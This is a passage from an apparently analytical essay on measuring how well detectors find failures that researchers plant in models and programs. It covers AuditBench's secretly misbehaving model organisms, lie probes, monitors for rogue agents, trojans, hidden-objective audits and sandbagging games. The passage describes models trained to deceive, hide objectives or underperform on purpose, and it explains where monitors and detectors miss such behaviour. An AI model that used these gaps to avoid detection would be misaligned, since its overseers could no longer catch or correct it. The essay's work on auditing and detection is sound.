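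AuditBench has no such controls. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the agent is instructed to find one, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. Szablewski and colleagues came closer by checking how often their scoring method for one quirk gave a positive result on models with a different quirk. For example, a submarine model has gone through much the same training as a cake model but should produce no signs of false beliefs about cakes.

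That comparison accounts for the general effects of fine-tuning, but not for traces of the topic. If a model learned from 40,000 *accurate* documents about baking cakes, its activations would probably also suggest cake baking. An agent that named the topic would then meet Minder and colleagues' lower standard for success, even though the model had no false beliefs. A better sham keeps the topic, format and amount of text the same and leaves out only the failure. For an AuditBench model, that could mean 40,000 documents in which evaluators question PRISM-4 about AI regulation and find its answers balanced.

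A sham control has the artefact, so the detector's false-alarm rate on it rises in the same way as its planted recall. If f is the false-alarm rate on untouched controls, the rate on sham controls is

F = 1 − (1 − f)(1 − a)

Suppose f = 0.02 for the detector with r = 0.3 and a = 0.8. Its recall on planted failures is then 0.86, and its false-alarm rate on sham controls is 0.80. The gap is only about 6 points, compared with 84 points when the controls are untouched.

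The small gap exposes the artefact but makes the detector look worse than it is, because its reaction to the artefact hides most of the failures it would have recognised anyway. An evaluator who has both kinds of control can correct for this:

r = 1 − (1 − D)(1 − f)/(1 − F)

Here the formula gives 1 − 0.14 × 0.98/0.196 = 0.3, the detector's true ability to recognise the failure. The formula holds only if the detector reacts to the artefact and the failure independently. It also becomes very imprecise when F is close to 1, because a few more or fewer sham controls then change the result a great deal.

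Each combination of topic and planting method needs its own sham, which can double the amount of training. Researchers also have to check that the sham training didn't plant something by accident. This happens easily, as with AuditBench's invented user messages.

### Whether the ranking of detectors survives

An evaluator can still identify the best detector from inflated scores if all the detectors react equally to the artefact, because planted recall then increases with r. But a detector with r = 0.5 that does not react to the artefact has a planted recall of 0.5, while one with r = 0.1 and a = 0.6 has a planted recall of 0.64. The evaluator would choose the second detector, which finds a fifth as many natural failures as the first.

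AuditBench's results show that the ranking of detection methods can depend on how the failure was planted. Five of its tools inspect or alter the model's activations. The table compares their average success with that of the agent using chat alone.

| Planting method | Secrecy training | Change with activation tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
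| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

A developer would add these tools to the agent after testing only on the first group, but would leave them out after testing only on either of the last two. On the demonstration-trained models with stronger secrecy training, scaffolded text completion no longer had a large lead, nine of the 12 additional tools did worse than chat alone, and none did better by more than 2.1 points.

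Some comparisons are more stable. Steering the models towards honesty lowered the agent's overall success from 35.5% to 22.3%, and Sheshadri and colleagues found it generally harmful. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads. This is a reason to reject the tool however the behaviour was planted.

A tool can also rank first by searching for traces of the planting. In a comment on Arcadia Alignment's note, another research team describes a tool that has a model organism write many texts, then selects those to which the organism assigns a much higher probability than a reference model does. The selected texts often contain the planted behaviour and sometimes exact passages from the training data. The team reports that an agent with this tool identified 73% of AuditBench's behaviours, more than with any other tool, and nearly all of those in the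 document-trained models. The team warns that models whose deception was not planted would not leak it in this way, so such scores could mislead people about which tools work.

A ranking that holds across several planting methods is better evidence than one from a single method, but the methods may share an artefact. For example, AuditBench's models all learned their behaviours through narrow fine-tuning, and all play the same fictional assistant.

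## Why planting tests only the failure classes someone has named

Planting the same behaviour in several ways protects a test against the artefacts of any one method, but someone still has to choose the behaviour. AuditBench's 56 models cover 14 behaviours because Sheshadri and colleagues thought of 14. If a real model had a fifteenth fault that nobody had considered, further runs on those 56 models would not tell anyone how well the agent finds it. The argument for this limit has four premises:

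1. To plant a failure, an evaluator needs a procedure that produces failures.
2. A procedure that produces a chosen class of failure has to start from a description of the class or an example of it.
3. A score is evidence about the classes in the test. It is evidence about other classes only if some further assumption links the two.
4. The test contains no failures from unnamed classes, those that the evaluator has not described well enough to plant.

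A detector's score on planted failures therefore puts no lower bound on its recall for unnamed classes, where it might find every failure or none.

On PA-Fault, the suite of edited agent records, the verifier Autorubric did much worse on one family of faults than on the rest. When given the full trace, it had a detection rate 0.71 above its false-alarm rate across all 13 families, but 0.94 below it on records where the agent's claims conflict with the stored state. All the families are the same size, so the average difference over the other 12 was about +0.85. If Sanayei and colleagues had not thought of the conflicting-claims family, they would have published the higher figure, and readers could not have detected the weakness from it.

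### How far total recall can vary

Let u be the share of natural failures that belong to unnamed classes. Then

total recall = (1 − u) × recall on named classes + u × recall on unnamed classes

Suppose a detector finds 90% of the natural failures in named classes, and 20% of all natural failures fall in unnamed classes (u = 0.2). The named classes contribute 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to total recall, and the unnamed classes contribute between 0 and 0.2. Total recall could therefore be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.92 with the same planted score.

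| Unnamed share, u | Lowest total recall | Highest total recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.855 | 0.905 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

The width of the range is u, so planting more failures does not narrow it. Going from 50 planted failures to 5,000 removes most of the sampling error but leaves these ranges unchanged. The example also understates the uncertainty, because it treats recall on natural failures in the named classes as known, when the planted score only estimates it. The value of u is also unknown, and estimating it requires a method other than planting.

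Unnamed classes have less effect on a comparison between two detectors. Suppose a second detector finds 80% of the failures in named classes, while the first finds 90%. If unnamed classes make up 20% of all failures (u = 0.2), the named classes give the first detector an 8-point lead in total recall. The second overtakes it only if its recall on unnamed classes is more than 40 points higher. If u is below about 9%, the second can't overtake the first, whatever their recall on unnamed classes.

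Unnamed classes can also distort the false-alarm rate, because an evaluator screening the controls for failures is unlikely to notice a kind that nobody has described.

### Random edits and the reach of their rules

Mutation seems to contradict the second premise because it uses fixed rules, called mutation operators, to plant faults that nobody needs to have imagined or described individually. For example, changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" in a login check might admit a user whose account expires at the very second they log in.

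The objection is partly right. The evaluator has to describe a kind of edit, and one kind of edit can have many kinds of consequence, including some that nobody foresaw. Mutation therefore samples some failures from classes that nobody has named, if classes are defined by their consequences. But the label records only that the program's behaviour changed, and the sample is limited to failures that the mutation operators can produce.

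Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980) tested the limits of that reach in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*. Their system applied 23 operators to Fortran programs. In a "beat the system" experiment on 11 programs containing 25 errors, a skilled programmer who knew where the errors were tried to write tests that caught every mutant but did not reveal the real error. An error counted as caught if the programmer could not do this.

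| Type of error | Errors | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong computation | 12 | 11 |
| Missing path (a whole special case left out) | 6 | 5 |
| Wrong condition | 3 | 2 |
| Missing computation | 3 | 2 |
| Missing clause in a condition | 1 | 0 |

Mutation testing caught 20 of the 25 errors. Tests that merely exercised every branch would have been sure to catch only eight, according to Budd and colleagues. They point out that this was a worst case, since an ordinary tester doesn't try to keep an error hidden. They attribute the five misses to their choice of mutation operators and think another set might catch many of them.

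The way they chose operators supports the premise. In early experiments they noticed that many Fortran errors came from programmers forgetting that a "DO" loop always runs at least once. They added an operator that makes the loop behave as those programmers had expected, so that anyone trying to catch the mutant has to think about the difference. After an error involving blank characters went undetected in a telegram-processing program, they suggested an operator that forces an expression to be blank. In both cases someone had to find the errors before anyone could write the operator.

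Later papers describe the same limit. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that standard operators may produce too many simple arithmetic and logical bugs and too few of the algorithmic and data-structure defects common in numerical code. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) cites researchers who wrote 15 security-aware operators for Java because the standard ones were unlikely to introduce comparable vulnerabilities. The paper itself is about a program that checks bundles of evidence. Its author used an operator that deletes statements at the places where the program refuses a bundle, and argues that a general-purpose run would not have targeted those places.

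*Minimum Complete MR Subsets under Semantic-Mutation Fault Models* (2026) uses five classes of operator for scientific software, each of which breaks one kind of regularity, such as the conservation of mass or the order of cause and effect. The paper is explicit about the limits of this approach: it doesn't claim that the five classes cover all possible faults, and its formal results are relative to the set of operators the evaluator chooses.

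An evaluator can plant more kinds of failure after studying natural ones. Of the 357 faults that Just and colleagues examined, 25 needed stronger mutation operators and seven needed new ones, a breakdown that *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) reuses. Those 32 faults became plantable because someone read them and saw what rule would imitate them. The other 63 faults that no mutant matched still couldn't be planted after someone had read them. An evaluator may therefore recognise a class of failure without being able to produce it.

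Evaluators could also create conditions in which failures tend to arise, without first describing the failures, as semi-natural benchmarks do. An agent given an impossible deadline may well fail in ways nobody expected, but the label then no longer comes from the planting.

Occasionally, planting leads people to a failure they weren't looking for. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) illustrates mutation with a small program that converts the line endings in text files. One test, a file with two kinds of line ending, should have caught one mutant but didn't, because the original program mishandled the file in the same way. One author had been using the program regularly and believed it was correct. In the score, this was just one more missed mutant. It helped to expose a natural fault only because a person wondered why the test had failed to catch it.

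### The coupling hypothesis

The third premise allows an assumption that links tested classes to untested ones. Software testers have relied on such an assumption since 1978. It is called the coupling hypothesis, and it holds that tests that catch all the simple faults in a program are sensitive enough to catch most complex faults as well. If it covered unnamed classes, it would raise the lowest possible total recall. In the example with u at 0.2, knowing that the detector finds at least half of the unnamed failures would raise that minimum from 0.72 to 0.82.

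*Fault-Based Testing* explains that a complex fault is equivalent to several small changes made together. A test that catches one of these changes will usually catch the complex fault too, unless the other changes mask the effect of that one.

Two faults can mask each other, but this takes some bad luck. Suppose a program computes a bill as quantity × price + delivery. One fault adds quantity and price instead of multiplying them, and another subtracts the delivery charge instead of adding it. The test is an order of four free samples with a delivery charge of 2, so the bill should be 2. The first fault alone gives 4 + 0 + 2 = 6, and the second alone gives 0 − 2 = −2, so the test catches either fault on its own. Both together give 4 + 0 − 2 = 2, and the test passes. One extra test exposes the pair: an item with a price of 1 and a delivery charge of 1 should cost 2, but with both faults it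 costs 1.

Budd and colleagues proved versions of the hypothesis for two very restricted kinds of program. One kind is the decision table, a list of rules that assign actions to combinations of yes-or-no conditions. A rule may ignore a condition, and each simple mutant changes one ignored condition to a required "yes" or "no". If every rule has a different set of actions and a few other assumptions hold, tests that use every rule and catch all these mutants also catch any other table that has the same conditions and actions but behaves differently from the original, however many entries have changed.

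The requirement that each rule have its own actions is essential, as Budd and colleagues show with two tables that violate it. The tables agree on eight inputs, which are enough to catch every simple mutant of the first table, but differ on a ninth. Budd and colleagues say that a general proof is not possible for ordinary programming languages because no procedure can always decide whether two programs are equivalent, so for those languages the hypothesis has to rest on experiments.

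The experiments on ordinary software are fairly favourable. Just and colleagues found that 73% of their natural faults were coupled to at least one mutant. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) studied almost 15 million mutants from six years at Google, where a tool shows programmers some of the mutants that their tests have missed. For serious faults that had since been repaired, they checked whether the tool would have reported an uncaught mutant in the change that introduced the fault, and whether the tests written for the repair caught that mutant. They conclude that mutants are coupled with such faults and that reporting the mutants could have prevented some of the faults. They also found that as programmers saw more mutants in a file, the tests caught more of the new mutants in that file, including ones for which nobody had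 written a test. The benefit therefore transferred from one planted fault to another, though all the mutants came from the same five operators.

*IBIR* (2020) reports much weaker coupling. Its system uses a bug report to plant faults that resemble the one reported. With five planted faults per natural fault, it produced at least one coupled fault for about 16% of the natural ones. Ordinary mutation did so for less than 1%, even with 100 planted faults per natural fault. Just and colleagues had on average more than 600 mutants per natural fault, all in the code that the repair had changed. This probably accounts for part of the difference. Coupling found with that many well-placed mutants is weak evidence about a test with a few mutants scattered over a program.

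Machine-learning models need a separate check, because an error in the training data or settings affects behaviour only through training. In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) compared mutants made by altering the data or code before training with mutants made by altering a trained model, for instance by changing its weights. Because training involves chance, they trained each model several times and measured how often each test input exposed the mutant and how often it exposed a real fault. Inputs that exposed a mutant made before training were significantly more likely to also expose the real fault than inputs that exposed a mutant made after training.

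This comparison does not show why mutants made before training do better. The developers of the leading tool for making them based its operators on studies of real faults, so its mutants may do better because they copy known mistakes, because training spreads their effects, or both. If copying is the reason, the result does not help with failure classes no one has named. The sample of real faults is also narrow. Ahmed and colleagues left out faults that crash the program, and they cite an earlier attempt to reproduce reported faults, which succeeded for only about 3%.

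Even where the evidence is good, the hypothesis covers less than the third premise needs. It applies only to tests that catch *all* the simple faults, so it doesn't cover a detector that finds 80% of planted failures. *Fault-Based Testing* likewise recommends aiming to catch every mutant in a sample, because a partial score is meaningful only if the mutants occur in the same proportions as real faults, an assumption the chapter calls implausible.

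The companion to this hypothesis, the competent programmer hypothesis, holds that a real program is close to a correct one. Budd and colleagues assume a programmer who understood the task well. The hypothesis therefore doesn't cover programs based on a misunderstanding of the task, which are a likely source of failures that nobody thought to plant.

The masking argument does not apply to every detector either. A test suite runs the program, so any change that alters the output can make a test fail. A model that reads an agent's transcript has no comparable mechanism. It may detect a wrong total and a missing tool call but still miss two agents helping each other hide a mistake, because that failure is not a combination of the other two. The coupling experiments also used only natural faults that people had already found.

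### Detectors that look for anything unusual

An anomaly detector doesn't need a list of failure classes. It learns what normal cases look like and flags whatever departs from them, so it can catch a failure that nobody described in advance. A class that hasn't been tested may therefore still be detectable. But the detector can catch a given class of failure only if that failure changes the features it measures, and a good score on another class doesn't show whether this one does.

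Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested how well one kind of anomaly detector generalizes. They used 660 runs of a language-model agent that serves simulated airline and shop customers. A run succeeds if it leaves the database in the right state, and 64 did. Most of the 596 failures were omissions, in which the agent stops before finishing the task, often by transferring the customer to a human. Only 66 failures contained a step that made the goal unreachable.

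Naagarajan and Streif rebuilt two families of detector that other researchers had designed for failures that change the shape of a run. One family looks for repetition in the agent's tool calls or in the wording of its steps. The other flags calls to the same tool several times in a row and sequences of tool calls that are rare in successful runs. They compared these with two simple counts and with their own detector, which measures how far the agent's activations are from those in successful runs. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen failed run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

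| What the detector measures | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Repeated tool calls | 0.570 |
| Repeated wording | 0.660 |
| Both kinds of repetition | 0.670 |
| Rare sequences of tool calls | 0.619 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Distance from normal activations | 0.787 |

The detector of repeated tool calls found repetition in 27.2% of the failed runs and 14.1% of the successful ones, so even if it raised an alarm at any repetition, it would miss almost three-quarters of the failures. An agent that gives up early has no reason to repeat its tool calls. Repeated wording is a somewhat better sign of failure because agents that give up tend to phrase their steps alike, but no detector of either kind scored higher than a plain count of steps.

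An evaluator who planted only loops could have reported high recall for the repetition detector without discovering that it is weaker on omissions. How much recall it loses on omissions is less clear, because the comparison has no matching score for loops. The detectors were also reimplementations, although AUROC scoring favoured them because it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

The activation detector is the best evidence for the objection. Naagarajan and Streif built its baseline from successful runs only, and it still detected omissions moderately well. At a threshold that flags 10% of successful runs, they report a precision of 0.25 if 5% of runs fail and 0.06 if 1% fail, which implies a recall of about 63%.

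The detector's performance varied with the type of failure, however. Its AUROC was 0.624 on runs in which no tool returned an error. On school arithmetic problems, where the failure is a confident wrong answer, its AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.81 depending on the model, and for one model comparing the text did slightly better. Naagarajan and Streif think that subtle harmful actions and coordination failures may need different signals. Even though the detector had never been told about any class of failure, its performance had to be measured separately on each new one.

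Anomaly detectors can also miss a failure that is common among the reference runs, because it looks normal. Suppose the agent never checks the customer's identity but usually leaves the database in the right state. Runs without the check would then make up the reference, and the detector would have no basis for flagging another. Naagarajan and Streif found that their detector remained useful when about 30% of its reference runs were unlabeled failures, but their result doesn't cover a failure present in nearly all of them.

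A language model acting as judge also needs no fixed list of failures, since it can be asked whether the run succeeded. In this experiment the judge scored 0.433, no better than guessing, and called 99% of the runs failures. This is weak evidence about judges in general, because Naagarajan and Streif used a single prompt and a fairly small model, Mistral-Small-24B, and gave it the conversation but not the database that success depended on.

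### Unknown to whom

Researchers often say that a detector has found "unknown" failures, but a failure unknown to one party may be familiar to another.

| Who lacks a description of the class | Can the evaluator plant it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The detector | Yes | Omissions, for a detector built to find repetition |
| The detector's user | Yes | A bias that the experimenters know about and the user does not |
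| The evaluator | Not on purpose | A fault that another team has already catalogued |
| Everyone | No | None, since giving one would name it |

Planting can test the first two kinds directly. For instance, an evaluator may hide the class from the people who build the detector. *EduPluginBench* (2026), a benchmark of faults in educational software, similarly holds back some of its operators to check whether its conclusions depend on the planting design, but someone still had to write those operators. If a class is unknown only to the evaluator, they can learn of it by reading more widely or asking others, but a class unknown to everyone has to turn up in the world before anyone can name it.

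A 2022 dispute about spurious signals in image classifiers shows how easily these meanings are confused. Spurious signals are features that a model relies on although they have nothing to do with the task. For example, a model that estimates bone age from hand X-rays might learn to use a hospital's tag in the corner of the image if most X-rays of young children carry one.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three such signals: a tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They added a signal to the training pictures of one class, trained a model, and checked that the model had learned to rely on the signal. They counted a model as spurious if it switched its answer to the chosen class more than 85% of the time when they added the signal to pictures it had assigned to other classes.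 For a normal model, the figure had to be below 10%.

They then examined three kinds of explanation method. Feature attribution highlights the parts of a picture that affected the answer, concept activation measures how much the answer depends on a concept the user specifies, and training point ranking lists the training pictures that influenced the answer most. When the experimenters knew the signal and chose pictures that contained it, the methods could often reveal the tag and the stripes but were less able to reveal the blur. When the pictures did not contain the signal, none of the methods gave a conclusive warning. Attribution methods also highlighted the tag in normal models that did not rely on it.

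Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds. They told only some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings for models with a planted signal and, for comparison, the uninformed participants' median ratings of normal models.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, uninformed | Spurious model, uninformed | Spurious model, informed |
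|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Feature attribution | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only informed participants using concept activation rejected the spurious models. This method requires someone to specify the concept, so it worked for people who knew what to specify. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for uninformed users. That is fair if the goal is for users to reject a bad model, but attribution and concept activation did lower uninformed users' median rating by a point for spurious models compared with normal ones, which means these users became less confident without finding the fault.

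Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They first objected to Adebayo and colleagues' measure of how well an explanation method reveals a known signal, because on a toy task heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965, while ideal heatmaps scored 1. They then replaced the human user with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether it came from a spurious model. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious models and 100 clean ones, used 70 of each to train the classifier, and tested it on the remaining 30 of each.

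Its accuracy ranged from 57% to 100%, depending on the signal, explanation method and set of pictures, compared with 50% for guessing. With heatmaps on one set of simple shapes, it was right at least 98% of the time, even for pictures from unrelated classes that did not contain the signal. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations contain a good deal of information about unknown spurious signals, much of it in a form that people can't see.

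The two results are compatible because Adebayo and colleagues' uninformed users did not know about the signal, while Cardozo and colleagues' classifier had been trained on 70 models with that same signal. The classifier experiment shows that a detector trained on that signal can find it, but it doesn't show that any detector would find a new one. Training the classifier on two of the signals and testing it on the third would have come closer to showing that.

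Both papers study small planted signals in image classifiers, and later research has moved on to language models. In AuditBench, the agent investigating the models was not told their hidden behaviours, but Sheshadri and colleagues had chosen every one. Naagarajan and Streif's activation detector went further than Cardozo and colleagues' classifier by learning from no failures.

Natural runs are also labeled differently, by checking the final state of the database, so nobody has to say how a run failed. A collection of these runs can therefore contain failures from classes that nobody has named, as long as those failures leave the database wrong.

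## Planting failures whose class is hidden from the detector's builders

Evaluators can hide a class of failure from the people who build or run the detector, but they can't plant a failure from a class that nobody has described. In a held-out-class test, the builders develop the detector on some classes of failure and then score it on another. In blind planting, a separate party chooses and plants the failures, and the people running the detector learn what was planted only after submitting their verdicts.

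A held-out-class test works only if cases from the held-out class have no influence on the detector. The builders must choose the training data, thresholds, prompt wording and method without using those cases. In blind planting, the planters must also hide which cases contain a failure, how many failures there are, what kind they are and, ideally, whether there are any.

### Scoring a detector on a class it was not built for

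*Catching Both Gray and Black Swans* (2022), a paper on anomaly detection, tests detectors in two settings. The "general setting" gives the detector a few example anomalies drawn at random from all the classes in the test, so the examples may cover most of those classes. The "hard setting" draws the examples from a single class and removes that class from the test. Only the hard setting is a held-out-class test, because every test anomaly belongs to a class missing from the examples.

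The test result also depends heavily on how the evaluator divides failures into classes. If "missing tool call" and "missing tool result" count as two classes, a detector developed on one will probably catch the other, because they are nearly the same failure. Holding out a whole family of related classes makes the test harder and better represents unknown failures.

When the new class really is different, the score can fall a long way. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trained small probes to detect lies told by four language models. The training lies came from models whose instructions told them to deceive the user about simple true-or-false statements. The probes were then scored on three other types of lie:

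- denying knowledge of an answer to a user who has stated a harmful purpose
- giving such a user a different answer from the one the model gives under neutral conditions
- claiming the opposite of its established description of itself, in a game

With the most data and the fullest access to the model's activations, the probes' average AUROC (0.5 for guessing) was 0.99 on the type of lie used in training and 0.67 on the new types. The probes for two of the models did no better than guessing on changed answers.

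More training data made the probes better on the familiar lies and slightly worse, on average, on new types. Performance on the new types held steady up to about 560 training transcripts and then declined. A builder who tested only on the familiar lies would therefore keep adding data without seeing that decline.

The results also suggest that a planting method shared between training and testing leaked information to the probes. For Llama, one of the four models, the score fell by only 0.18 on the game but by 0.49 on changed answers. The game's instructions can tell the model to lie, as the training instructions did. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* suggests that the probes may partly have learned to recognise the effect of such an instruction. If so, the game was not fully held out, because the evaluators withheld its type of lie from training but could still produce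 it with the same kind of instruction.

*Did you lie?* (2026) tested lie detectors on models prompted to lie and on models trained to lie. Detectors that use a model's activations or word probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies they flag and the share of honest cases they leave unflagged) of 0.81 to 0.85 on the prompted models and 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained ones. Guessing would give 0.50. Some of the drop may come from answers wrongly labeled as lies. The paper surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

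It is hard to hide a class of failure from a detector built on a language model. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of rogue AI agents, left out one category of misbehaviour at a time. For a language model acting as judge, this meant deleting the category's examples from the prompt, and the judge's score for early intervention fell by an average of only 0.02. But the judge's training data presumably already covered supply-chain attacks, one of the categories. The small drop shows that the judge hardly needs the examples in the prompt, but not that it would recognise a kind of misbehaviour absent from its training data.

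*StepShield* also tested a monitor made of fixed text-matching rules, whose score fell by an average of 0.07. These rules are not trained, so leaving a category out of the test could not remove it from the rules. If the rule writers worked from the same list of categories as the planters, they already knew the categories that were meant to be hidden. The same would happen if builders designed a detector around MAST, the catalogue of agent errors, and a separate team planted errors from it.

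### Searching for planted blind spots

Some detectors must identify what the failure is, whereas the lie detectors only had to answer one fixed question. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that search for a classifier's blind spots, which are groups of images that share a recognisable feature and on which the classifier does much worse than on other images. The search method receives the classifier and a set of labelled images, but no list of features to check.

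To score such methods, Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck, which generates simple pictures of coloured shapes and trains a classifier to say whether a picture contains a square. It plants a blind spot by picking a combination of features, such as a square together with a circle, and giving every training picture with that combination the wrong label, so that the classifier learns the mistake. Plumb and colleagues generated 100 classifiers with one to three blind spots each, and confirmed that the classifiers were about 99% accurate outside the blind spots and almost always wrong inside them.

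Each search method could return up to ten groups of pictures. A group belonged to a blind spot if at least 80% of the group's pictures came from that blind spot, and a method had discovered the blind spot if the groups belonging to it together contained at least 80% of its pictures. Plumb and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs. The classifier might have to detect an animal, and the blind spot might be zebras or elephants with people. Finding blind spots in photographs is harder, so they lowered both thresholds to 50%.

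| Method | Blind spots found, shapes | False discoveries, shapes | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

False discoveries are returned groups that belong to no planted blind spot. Plumb and colleagues left out classifiers for which a method found nothing, so Barlow's 3% false discovery rate covers only the runs in which it found something. They could not calculate the rate for photographs, because a classifier trained on photographs probably has natural blind spots too, and a group that matches no planted blind spot may be a correct discovery of a natural one.

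Every method did much worse on photographs than on the shapes, despite the easier thresholds, and the ranking of Spotlight and Domino reversed. On both kinds of image, all the methods found a smaller share of the blind spots when a classifier had several, which matters because earlier evaluations had mostly planted one. They also had more trouble with narrowly defined blind spots, except for Spotlight on the shapes.

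The search methods had no access to the features that defined a blind spot, but Plumb and colleagues tuned each method's settings on 20 further classifiers from the same generator, whose blind spots they knew. They point out that developers in practice don't have known blind spots to tune on, and that the choice of settings makes a large difference. They wrote the planting tool and also designed PlaneSpot, one of the detectors being tested. On photographs, PlaneSpot's lead over Domino is small enough to be chance.

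In the main experiment with photographs, the classifiers learned all the intended blind spots in only 65 of 90 cases, and were less likely to learn the narrow ones. Excluding the other 25 cases ensured that the blind spots recorded as planted were real, but it made the test easier. Plumb and colleagues leave open whether blind spots planted with wrong training labels differ from natural ones.

### Hidden signals in physics

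Physicists have taken secrecy further by not telling analysts whether any artificial signals were planted at all. The LIGO and Virgo observatories look for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space produced by events such as the merger of two black holes. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) describes how staff can imitate a wave by moving a detector's mirrors in a precalculated pattern. They usually mark these artificial signals in the data. In a "blind injection challenge", they left a small number unmarked, and that number could be zero.

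The best-known case occurred in September 2010, when the analysts found a strong candidate and nicknamed it the Big Dog, after the constellation Canis Major. A small team had sworn to keep silent until the "opening of the envelope", according to *Gravitational Waves* (2012), so the rest of the collaboration analysed the event and wrote up the results as if it might be real. The event was an injection, and *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) reports that the search identified it as a gravitational-wave candidate with high probability, and counts the exercise as a success.

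Revealing the planted signal too soon spoiled part of an earlier exercise. The signal fell in a period of strong ground vibration, and a data-quality rule removed it from the main list of events. The analysts had planned to look through the removed events for anything significant. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) reports that they did this only after learning the details of the injection, so nobody can know whether they would have found the signal without being told.

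These injections hid a signal's existence, timing and properties, but not its class. The Big Dog imitated the merger of two compact objects, which the search was designed to find. Blind planting of this kind tests whether people and software recognise a known class of failure without being warned.

*The LHC Olympics 2020* (Kasieczka, Nachman and colleagues, 2021) describes a challenge that also concealed the class. More than a dozen teams searched simulated particle collisions for signs of an unknown particle. They developed their methods on a million ordinary collisions and 100,000 that contained a signal, a particle with a mass of 3.5 TeV that decays into two lighter ones. (Physicists measure particle mass in units of energy, and one TeV is 1,000 GeV.) The teams then received three "black boxes" of unlabelled data.

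| Box | What the organisers hid | Result of the blind entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A signal of the same form as the development signal, with different masses | Four of nine gave the correct main mass |
| 2 | Nothing | Four of five reported a new particle |
| 3 | A particle of 4.2 TeV with two different patterns of decay | None of five found it |

The first box resembles an ordinary test on new cases from a familiar class, and even there only one entry was also accurate about the lighter particles and the size of the signal. One method trained on the labelled development data reported masses of 3.5 TeV, 500 GeV and 100 GeV for the new particles. These are the masses in the development data, while the true ones were 3.823 TeV, 732 GeV and 378 GeV. The method's developers concluded that it was specific to the type of new physics in the development data.

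The same five methods produced the entries for the second and third boxes. Four reported something new in the third box, which contained a signal, and four did so in the second, which was empty. Their alarms therefore did not distinguish a box with a signal from a box without one, and all their descriptions of particles in the third box were wrong. Without the empty box, the four alarms on the third might have looked like partial success.

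Kasieczka and colleagues think that methods tuned too closely to the development signal probably had trouble with the different structure of the signal in the third box. But that signal was also harder to find for other reasons. The organisers had split it between two decay patterns so that a team that found only one would not see a significant excess, and one pattern offered few of the clues that the methods relied on. A test with only one hidden class can't separate the effect of the signal being new from the effect of it being difficult.

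To make the first box more realistic, the organisers changed the simulator's settings so that the box's ordinary collisions differed from those in the development data. One of the changes accidentally created an artefact, a bump in these collisions, and one team flagged it as the anomaly. The team had found something unusual in the data, but not what the organisers had planted.

### Blind searches for hidden behaviour in AI models

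*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes TrojAI, a long programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2019 to study trojans in AI models. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Test teams planted trojans in some models, and research teams submitted detectors to be run on models they could not see.

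The research teams knew they were looking for trojans, but not which models had one or what triggered it. Although they knew the class of failure, methods that worked on image recognition often failed on language, and adapting a method to a new kind of model took significant work. Reese and colleagues also found that models can develop "natural trojans" when they learn a false shortcut from their training data, such as always associating cows with grass. Models without a planted trojan are therefore not always clean controls.

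In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when the high score is a mistake. (Reward models score a model's answers during training.) Four teams investigated the model without knowing this objective or how the model had acquired it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model queries, did not.

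Only the fourth team lacked access, and it lacked both kinds, so the game cannot show which kind mattered more or whether that team was just less lucky. Access to the training data also makes the result harder to apply to natural failures, because a team can search the data for the text that planted the objective, but an objective that emerged by accident might have no such text.

All four teams had a model with a hidden objective, so the game could not measure false alarms. AuditBench's agent also had instructions to look for a planted behaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues had developed its tools on six of the 14 behaviours. An investigator who knows there is something to find can keep looking until something turns up, but in ordinary use the same persistence would also produce false alarms on healthy models.

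Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, added benign models for this reason. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which scored below their ability on at least one task. A blue team of the same size had to say which ones, and a referee enforced the rules. To win, the blue team had to

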